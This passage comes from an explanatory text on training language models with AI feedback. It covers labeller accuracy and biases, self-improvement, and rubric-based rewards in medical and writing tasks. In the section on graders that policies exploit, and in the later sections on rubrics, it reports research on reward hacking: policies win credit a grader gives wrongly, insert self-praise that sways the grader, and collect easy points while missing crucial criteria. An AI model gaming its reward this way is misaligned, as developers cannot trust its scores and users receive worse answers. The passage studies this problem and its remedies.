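4. imitation of GPT-4 answers on 10 per cent of the prompts, then GPT-4's preference labels on the rest.

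Adding GPT-4's preference labels to training on GPT-3.5's answers raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points in some cases. But training on GPT-4's answers alone did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's labels to that training improved win rates little or not at all. Experiments with Claude in place of GPT-4 gave the same result.

The design may have made the fourth method look weak. Each preference pair contained one answer from GPT-4 and one from the model in training. GPT-4 presumably chose its own answer in most of these pairs. If so, the labels mostly taught the model what it had already learned in the imitation step.

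Sharma and colleagues used a simulation to suggest why imitating a strong teacher can improve a student model more than training on preference labels. In a set of 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitation moves the student directly to the teacher's level. Training on preference labels for 500,000 pairs of the student's own answers also improves it, but it stays well below the teacher because it almost never produces a very good answer that training could reinforce.

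In an experiment with real models, however, it made little difference whether a model learned from labels on its own answers or on another model's. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1 per cent with labels on its own answers and 68.5 per cent with labels on Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0 per cent with labels on its own answers and 47.6 per cent with labels on Mistral's. The choice of base model mattered far more, so the simulation explains only part of the result.

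These results don't contradict those of Lee and colleagues, who compared AI labels with human labels rather than with AI demonstrations. But in their summarisation experiment, too, imitating PaLM 2 Large might have worked as well as learning from its labels. A stronger labeller can't account for all their gains, because evaluators still preferred the trained policy in one experiment on helpful dialogue where the labeller and the starting policy were the same model.

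Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim to instruction-following and accept that AI labels may be useful for safety, or when the policy already produces some very good answers. They don't extend the claim to human labels. People find it easier to compare answers than to write them, but for a language model comparing can cost more, because it has to read two answers instead of writing one.

### Problems that the labeller can't solve

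A labeller may also be accurate on one kind of prompt and unreliable on another. In *HRLAIF*, Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label answers to several kinds of prompt, then asked people to check 500 pairs from each main category. The table's second column gives GPT-3.5's accuracy when it judged unaided, and the third gives the accuracy of a hybrid method that checked answers to multiple-choice and mathematics problems against reference answers.

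| Type of prompt | GPT-3.5 alone | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Reasoning, reading and summaries | 57% | 57% |

On multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 did no better than chance. It often couldn't find the right answer itself, and it tended to prefer answers that were more detailed and better presented. Even if its errors had been random, each mathematics label, at 56 per cent accuracy, would be worth only (2 × 0.56 − 1)², or about 1.4 per cent, of a perfect label. At 80 per cent accuracy, it would be worth 36 per cent.

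The hybrid method first uses a verifier to compare each final answer with the reference. Every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and wrong answers tie with each other. The labeller, a language model, then ranks only the correct answers by the quality of their reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy on each set of labels and had people evaluate the policies on 240 prompts. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on GPT-3.5's unaided labels to the starting model, with a win ratio of 58 per cent, but found 140 of its answers satisfactory, compared with 151 for the starting model. The policy trained with the hybrid method had a win ratio of 57 per cent and 156 satisfactory answers.

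One example shows how an answer can be more appealing but less useful. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting model gave only that line. The policy trained on unaided labels recited a long passage and added inaccurate commentary.

A difference of 11 answers in 240 is small, but the benchmark scores also favour hybrid labels. After 360 training steps, the average score on four tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with unaided labels, but had hardly changed with hybrid labels. A current model would make fewer such labelling mistakes than GPT-3.5, but the problem would return on any task too hard for the labeller to check.

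### Order, length and self-preference

AI labellers also have biases unrelated to an answer's content. The easiest to measure is order bias. Developers show the labeller a pair of answers, then swap their order and ask again. If it picks the same position both times, it has chosen two different answers. In Lee and colleagues' tests on summaries, PaLM 2 Large picked the same position twice on 18 per cent of pairs and PaLM 2 XS on 56 per cent. In these cases, the large model nearly always favoured the first position, while the small one favoured the second.

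The usual correction is to average the two results. Suppose a labeller gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.2 when it comes second. The average is 0.5, a tie, which is right if the labeller was responding only to position. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, which still favours A. Averaging doubles the labelling cost and recovers no information from pairs that the labeller judged purely by position.

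Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be better. Developers can compare how often the labeller and a group of people choose the longer answer from the same pairs. If people choose it 55 per cent of the time and the labeller 65 per cent, the labeller has a length bias of 10 percentage points relative to those people. Developers can then balance the training data so that preferred and rejected answers have similar lengths, or correct for length statistically. Neither method removes a preference for other signs of effort, such as headings or a confident tone.

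Self-preference is a labeller's tendency to favour answers that it wrote or that resemble its own style. A model may choose its own answers 60 per cent of the time because they are better, so testing for this bias requires an independent standard, such as human verdicts or answers known to be correct. If people choose those answers only 50 per cent of the time, the 10-point difference suggests self-preference. Using a labeller from a different developer, or several labellers, reduces the bias unless their training has given them similar preferences.

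Self-preference could also have affected Sharma and colleagues' main results. GPT-4 labelled the preference pairs and judged the final test, which included models trained to imitate GPT-4. If GPT-4 rates its own style too highly, imitation would look better than it is. Using Claude as the imitated model, the labeller and the judge would not reveal this bias, because Claude could rate its own style too highly as well.

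### Less noise, more bias

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats the common rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of noise but not of bias.

Suppose people are evenly divided between two styles of answer, and a developer wants to estimate this split. With n unbiased human labels, the typical error is 50/√n percentage points, or 5 points with 100 labels. An AI labeller that favours one style by 5 points will still be off by 5 points, however many labels it produces. In this example, more than 100 human labels would typically give a better estimate than a million AI labels.

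Human labels can be biased too, so a large enough budget does not always make them more accurate than AI labels, contrary to the rule. Annotators favour length and flattery, and Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers. If the annotators in the example had a bias of 6 points, the AI labels would be closer to the truth however many human labels the developer bought.

The claim that AI labels have little noise is only partly true. A model set to always output its most probable token gives the same verdict each time it sees the same prompt, but PaLM 2 XS changed its choice on most pairs when only the order of the two responses changed. Averaging several verdicts is a better test of noise, because it reduces random errors but not systematic ones. When Lee and colleagues averaged verdicts from several samples of the labeller's reasoning, agreement with people fell, which suggests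 that randomness wasn't the main problem. Bai and colleagues, however, got a small improvement by averaging five samples on their own comparisons.

An annotator with odd tastes affects only their own labels, whereas a developer may use one AI labeller for the whole dataset, so its biases can affect every label. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model more robust than using one. But varying the principle can't remove a bias that the labeller has under all 16. Finding such a bias requires a set of human labels that the developer trusts.

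### What a model can teach itself

In self-rewarding training, the policy scores its own answers, trains on the scores and repeats the process. This loop adds no information about the outside world, so the policy can improve only by making better use of the information it already has.

The experiment by Lee and colleagues in which the labeller and starting policy were the same model is an example. They asked the model to rate answers from 1 to 10 and used the ratings directly as rewards, without a separate reward model. To get a finer score, they weighted each rating by its probability:

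score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the model gives a probability of 0.1 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.4 to 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.3. On helpful dialogue, evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting model 66 per cent of the time. The labeller stayed fixed during training, so the process was only one round of self-improvement.

Direct scoring also did better than training a reward model on the same labeller's preferences. Evaluators preferred its summaries 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that a fixed reward model goes out of date as the policy changes, while the labeller judges each new answer directly. However, direct scoring requires running the labeller throughout training.

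Self-training can work if a model is better at judging answers than at writing them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives one reason why a model might be better at judging. A model can easily calculate the probability of a complete answer, but finding its most probable answer may require searching through an enormous number of possible answers.

Suppose a model starts an answer with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and "No" 40 per cent. After "Yes", it is equally likely to give any of ten explanations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.06. After "No", it gives one explanation 90 per cent of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Choosing the most likely token at each step leads to "Yes", although the most likely complete answer begins with "No". Training the model to favour answers with a high overall probability, which the paper calls sharpening,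 would correct this. Sharpening would not help if the model's most likely answer were wrong.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures a model's potential for self-improvement by the generation-verification gap, which is how much the average quality of its answers rises when they are weighted according to a verifier's scores. The verifier can be the model itself. Suppose a model is right 40 per cent of the time, and its own check passes 80 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 32 right and 18 wrong ones pass, so keeping only those that pass raises accuracy to 64 per cent, a gap of 24 percentage points.

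The effect of a second round depends on the kind of mistakes the check makes. If they are random, and training reproduces the selected mix of answers exactly, a second round raises accuracy from 64 to 83 per cent. But if the check is biased and always accepts the same kinds of wrong answer, the 18 wrong answers that passed the first time will pass again, and the second round adds nothing, even after a large gain in the first.

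The gap also shrinks as the model improves. A model that is right 99 per cent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Judging is also not always easier than answering. A labeller may have to solve a mathematics problem to compare two answers to it, as GPT-3.5's results in *HRLAIF* suggest. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models were often better at generating answers than at telling good answers from bad ones.

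Models can get better at checking with practice. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), researchers alternated between training models to solve problems and training them to check their own solutions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, this raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.2 to 22.7 per cent, and it worked better than training on solutions alone or on both tasks at once. The gain is modest, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would carry over to tasks such as writing, where the model has no correct answer to check against.

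### Theories of why AI feedback works

A model can give a harmful answer and still recognise that the answer is harmful. Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, proposes that pre-training on internet text leaves a model with a representation of human values, which it doesn't necessarily use when it writes. In this account, values correspond to directions in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and a written principle makes the model use those directions when it compares two answers.

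In the wifi example, the model continues a helpful conversation in the way its training made most likely. When the model is given a principle about harm, what it has learned about privacy and the law affects its output. If Young is right, AI feedback transfers knowledge from the model's judgements to its behaviour, and it can't teach values the model never learned. The hypothesis also fits Bai and colleagues' finding that larger models were better at identifying harm, but so does any theory in which larger models are more capable.

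In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2026) ask why reinforcement learning with a reward model would do better than training the policy directly on preference labels, whether human or AI, when training a reward model adds no information to those labels. They found most support for the explanation that judging is often simpler than generating. A simple reward model takes relatively little data to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model.

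A rule that a summary must mention the main event and invent nothing is much simpler than a procedure for writing such summaries. A few labels might be enough to learn the rule, and the policy can then train on new posts without further labels. But the labels may be wrong. If a labeller consistently rewards a confident tone, a few labels might be enough to learn that rule too.

### Dividing the work between people and models

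Developers have combined human and AI labels in several ways. Bai and colleagues had people judge helpfulness and a language model judge harm. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, had a language model judge helpfulness for DeepSeek-R1.

Human labels can also guide the AI labeller. The Skywork-Reward-V2 team did this by giving language models examples that people had verified. Judging by that project's results, this is more promising than pooling human and AI labels, as Lee and colleagues did, though the two projects used different data and models.

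The evidence favours choosing between AI and human labels by how well the AI labeller does on each kind of prompt, rather than by broad objective. A developer can have trusted annotators judge a few hundred response pairs for each kind and compare their verdicts with the labeller's. In *HRLAIF*, this check would have supported using GPT-3.5 for open questions but not for multiple choice. Where agreement is low, the developer can supply reference answers, use a stronger labeller or pay for human labels.

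Developers also use AI feedback for more than labeling preference pairs. Lambert describes how they now use the same kind of model judge to evaluate finished models and to score answers against written criteria, which lets them apply reinforcement learning to tasks without a verifiable answer.

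## Rubrics written by people and applied by models

In rubric-based training, a specialist writes weighted criteria for a task once, and a language model, the grader, checks every rollout against them. The grader can apply the criteria to any answer to the task, whereas an expert's comparison of two answers only judges those two.

This lets each hour of expert time cover more answers. In an hour, a doctor can make two of the half-hour comparisons priced earlier, which cover at most four answers. If the doctor instead spends the hour writing a rubric for one prompt, and training uses 16 rollouts per prompt and five passes through the prompts, the grader applies the rubric to 80 answers. That rises to 2,000 if the developer reuses the rubric in 25 training runs. A rubric also makes the reward less sparse, because an answer that meets 6 of 10 equally weighted criteria earns 0.6 instead of zero.

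### From criteria to advantages

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table simplifies the paper's rubric and adds a penalty for illustration.

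| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | +5 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | +5 | yes | no |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | +4 | no | no |
| Shows the arithmetic | +3 | yes | yes |
| Recommends the full 780 mEq in that time | −5 | no | yes |
| Points | | 13 | 3 |

Dividing by the 17 points available gives rewards of 0.76 and 0.18. Suppose the GRPO group has two more answers. C calculates the 780 correctly but never recommends a dose, and D only states the formula.

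| Answer | Rubric reward | Advantage with rubric | Advantage if all criteria must hold | Advantage if only the dose counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | +1.53 | 0 | +1.73 |
| B | 0.18 | −1.13 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 0.47 | +0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 0.29 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.58 |

The policy learns nothing here from a pass-or-fail reward for a perfect answer. A reward that checks only the dose distinguishes A from the others, but it gives the dangerous answer B the same score as C and D, which are merely incomplete. The rubric ranks all four answers, but it also gives C a positive advantage even though C never answers the question.

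### HealthBench and the writing of criteria

Many experiments on rubrics use HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it, and it contains 5,000 conversations. Gunjal and colleagues report that it has 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation.

Good criteria are narrow enough for a grader to answer each one yes or no. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had annotators write criteria that each covered one point, did not overlap and made sense on their own. Their rubrics averaged 10.4 criteria for general prompts and 18.0 for expert problems in science and mathematics.

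The best evidence on how well models apply such criteria comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders in medicine and science. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and unmet criteria equally. That is within the range of agreement between people reported for HealthBench. A strong model can therefore roughly replace a second human grader, but it may not stay accurate once a policy trains against it.

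### Training results

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
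| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubric improved scores by 12 points over direct rating, but by only about 4 over rating against a reference answer. Without a reference answer, rubrics added 0.3 points, too little to support the researchers' claim that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which favours a policy trained on them. But in a separate run on science questions, rubric training also beat direct rating on a multiple-choice test, by about 7 per cent in relative terms.

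None of these baselines was a reward model trained on preference labels. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used one as a baseline for Chinese writing in *Writing-Zero*. They trained one version of Qwen3-32B on scores from a reward model built from 200,000 preference pairs, and another on the judgments of a grader that compared two answers at a time. The grader drafted principles for the request, wrote a critique and scored both answers from 0 to 10. They picked one rollout at random from each group as the reference and gave every other rollout an advantage of +1 if the grader preferred it to the reference and −1 otherwise.

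On the researchers' own test of 211 requests, the starting model scored 1.23, the version trained with the reward model 2.83 and the version trained by pairwise grading 3.84. The reward-model version had begun producing gibberish early in training, yet it scored higher than the pairwise version on the public WritingBench test, 8.87 to 8.29. The pairwise version's answers were 31 per cent shorter, and the passages justifying its own work were about a seventh as long.

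The advantage was much smaller when training started from a model that had already learned to imitate good answers. On 166 items, human evaluators preferred pairwise grading 28 times and the reward model 18 times, with 120 ties. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. The two methods also used different update rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the grader.

The pairwise grader predicted human choices less accurately than the reward model (57.5 per cent compared with 64.7 on creative writing). As in Lee and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on held-out labels was a poor predictor of usefulness in training. Jia and colleagues had to stop training the grader early because dynamic sampling was discarding over 95 per cent of prompts by the end, so it might have improved further.

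### Graders that policies can exploit

A policy can raise its reward by finding answers the grader wrongly accepts. To measure this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

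| Grader in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training came from credit that the grader gave wrongly. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score with the stronger grader was still rising at the end of training.

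Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, they accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion, such as one that gave a dose without the required time limit. In 35 per cent, they credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 per cent, they accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. Splitting compound criteria should help with the first kind, but the other two depend on how carefully the grader checks the answer against the criterion.

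Policies can also learn to sway a grader by praising their own answers. Rezaei and colleagues cite earlier research in which a policy learned to insert remarks such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the grader that the advice was relevant. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave a grader known biases, which let them identify when policies began to exploit those biases.

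One remedy is a stronger grader, but it costs more to run on every rollout. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the policy trains on a changing list. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of when to stop training. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger models rated the policy highest.

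### Criteria that leave out what matters

Even a perfect grader can only check what the rubric contains. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same 9 points as one that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

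Mahmoud and colleagues found that such omissions can outweigh the gains from training. In their medical run with the stronger grader, the three frontier models chose the trained policy over the starting model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

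The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6 per cent covered errors or unwanted content. An expert can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than they can list all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers didn't retrain with a different balance of criteria, so the cause remains unproven.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the points. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that a referral should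 not be buried in text. Shortening answers by 42 per cent did not change the score on the physicians' criteria, so length alone wasn't the cause.

With a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the crucial decision by collecting easy points, as answer C did in the bicarbonate example. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if every criterion in it holds. If a policy meets the criteria independently, meeting one of them is worth

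weight of the group × probability that all the others in the group hold

In a group of three criteria with a total weight of 3, if the other two hold with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5, meeting the third is worth 0.3 points on average instead of 1. If the other two each hold with a probability of 0.9, it is worth 2.43. The policy therefore gains most by completing groups. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit, for example if the response delays urgent care.

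ProRubric scored 35.0 on the case-specific criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' criteria. Both scores are better than the weighted sum's, but the second is still far below the untrained model's. Grouping also brings back some of the sparsity that rubrics are meant to remove. Suppose the bicarbonate rubric had one group for the calculation and another for the dose, its explanation and the penalty. A, B and C would all complete the first group and fail the second, so all three, including the best answer and the dangerous one, would get an advantage of +0.58.

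The damage was limited to some subjects. When two model judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model in medicine. They preferred the trained model in dialogue, and almost always preferred it in writing. They disagreed completely in science.

### Rubrics that stop telling answers apart

A rubric becomes useless for training once every answer meets it. If a policy meets each of ten criteria 98 per cent of the time, independently, all eight answers in a group will get full marks 20 per cent of the time. If it meets each criterion 99.5 per cent of the time, this rises to 67 per cent.

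*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often groups were uniform in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that alternated between learning to answer prompts and learning to write rubrics. Between steps 200 and 800, 27 to 32 per cent of groups were uniform, rising to 44 per cent by step 1,000. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training.

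Uniform scores can mean that the rubric misses real differences or that the answers are alike. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how varied the answers are. The system skips the group if the answers are nearly identical. Otherwise, it saves the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and later trains the rubric writer to separate them. This beat the fixed alternation on all eight tasks tested. But when the old scores are tied, an arbitrary rule decides which answer counts as better, so the rubric writer may learn a distinction unrelated to quality.

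*RARE* (2026) reports a cleaner test of rubric revision, using animation and live-action scriptwriting. The researchers trained two copies of the policy from the same checkpoint for 20 steps, one with the original shared rubric and the other with a revised one. The revised rubric led to better scripts at all three checkpoints they tried.

Some methods, such as *EvoRubric* (2026), also remove criteria that every answer meets, which saves grading. Such a criterion adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect GRPO's advantages until an answer fails it. But if the developer has removed the safe-dose criterion, the reward won't penalise a later answer that gives an unsafe dose.

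New criteria can come from the policy's own answers. Rezaei and colleagues had o3-mini compare eight pairs of answers per prompt, each with one answer from the current policy and one from an earlier version, and turn the differences into about eight new criteria. Adding them to human-written rubrics improved results by up to 8 per cent over those rubrics alone. This method can catch habits, such as self-praise, that the rubric's writers did not anticipate.

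*Chasing the Tail* (2025) draws criteria from strong answers because mistakes among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm. If the penalty on distance from the starting model, used in earlier examples, has a weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer scoring 0.9 over one scoring 0.4 by e^5, or about 148. Misranking two poor answers hardly matters, because the trained model will rarely produce either.

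### Model-written and expert-written rubrics

If models could write rubrics as well as experts do, developers would need little of the experts' time. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, model-written rubrics did about as well as human-written ones, but only when the model had a reference answer, which may have supplied much of the expert knowledge.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on 1,147 pairs of answers, many chosen because the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their criteria. Models that judged with their own rubrics picked the better answer at most about 58 per cent of the time. Giving them the human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points, and using more computation to generate rubrics didn't close the gap. Models were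 good at checking explicit instructions but often missed unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

The difference looks much smaller when experts only read and rate the rubrics. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-written rubrics for agent tasks at 4.3 out of 5 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, compared with 4.6 and 4.5 for expert-written ones. The model-written rubrics mainly missed unusual cases, such as what an agent should do when a website limits its requests. RubricBench is the more demanding test because a rubric can seem nearly complete and still lack the one criterion that separates two answers.

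A poor rubric can be worse than none. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model judge averaged 87.0 on three general preference benchmarks without a rubric and 78.5 with rubrics it had written itself. With learned rubrics it averaged 87.2, while a reward model trained on preferences averaged 90.3. On precise instructions, however, the judge with learned rubrics scored 81.9 and the reward model 64.1. Rubrics seem most useful when a good answer has to meet specific requirements.

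Automatic methods of writing rubrics are improving. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) generates several rubrics, keeps the one that best separates sample answers, then adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Scores from its rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9 per cent better than those from the best rival method. Training on its rubrics improved HealthBench performance by 4.5 per cent over the strongest rival. The researchers work for a vendor, Handshake AI. Outperforming other automatic methods also doesn't show that theirs matches experts.

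Developers can also reduce the work experts have to do by reusing criteria across prompts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) selects the relevant items for each prompt from a shared set, so a single criterion about emergency referrals could serve every prompt that describes an emergency. Policies trained this way did better on HealthBench than those trained on model-written rubrics, and about as well as those trained on HealthBench's own rubrics.
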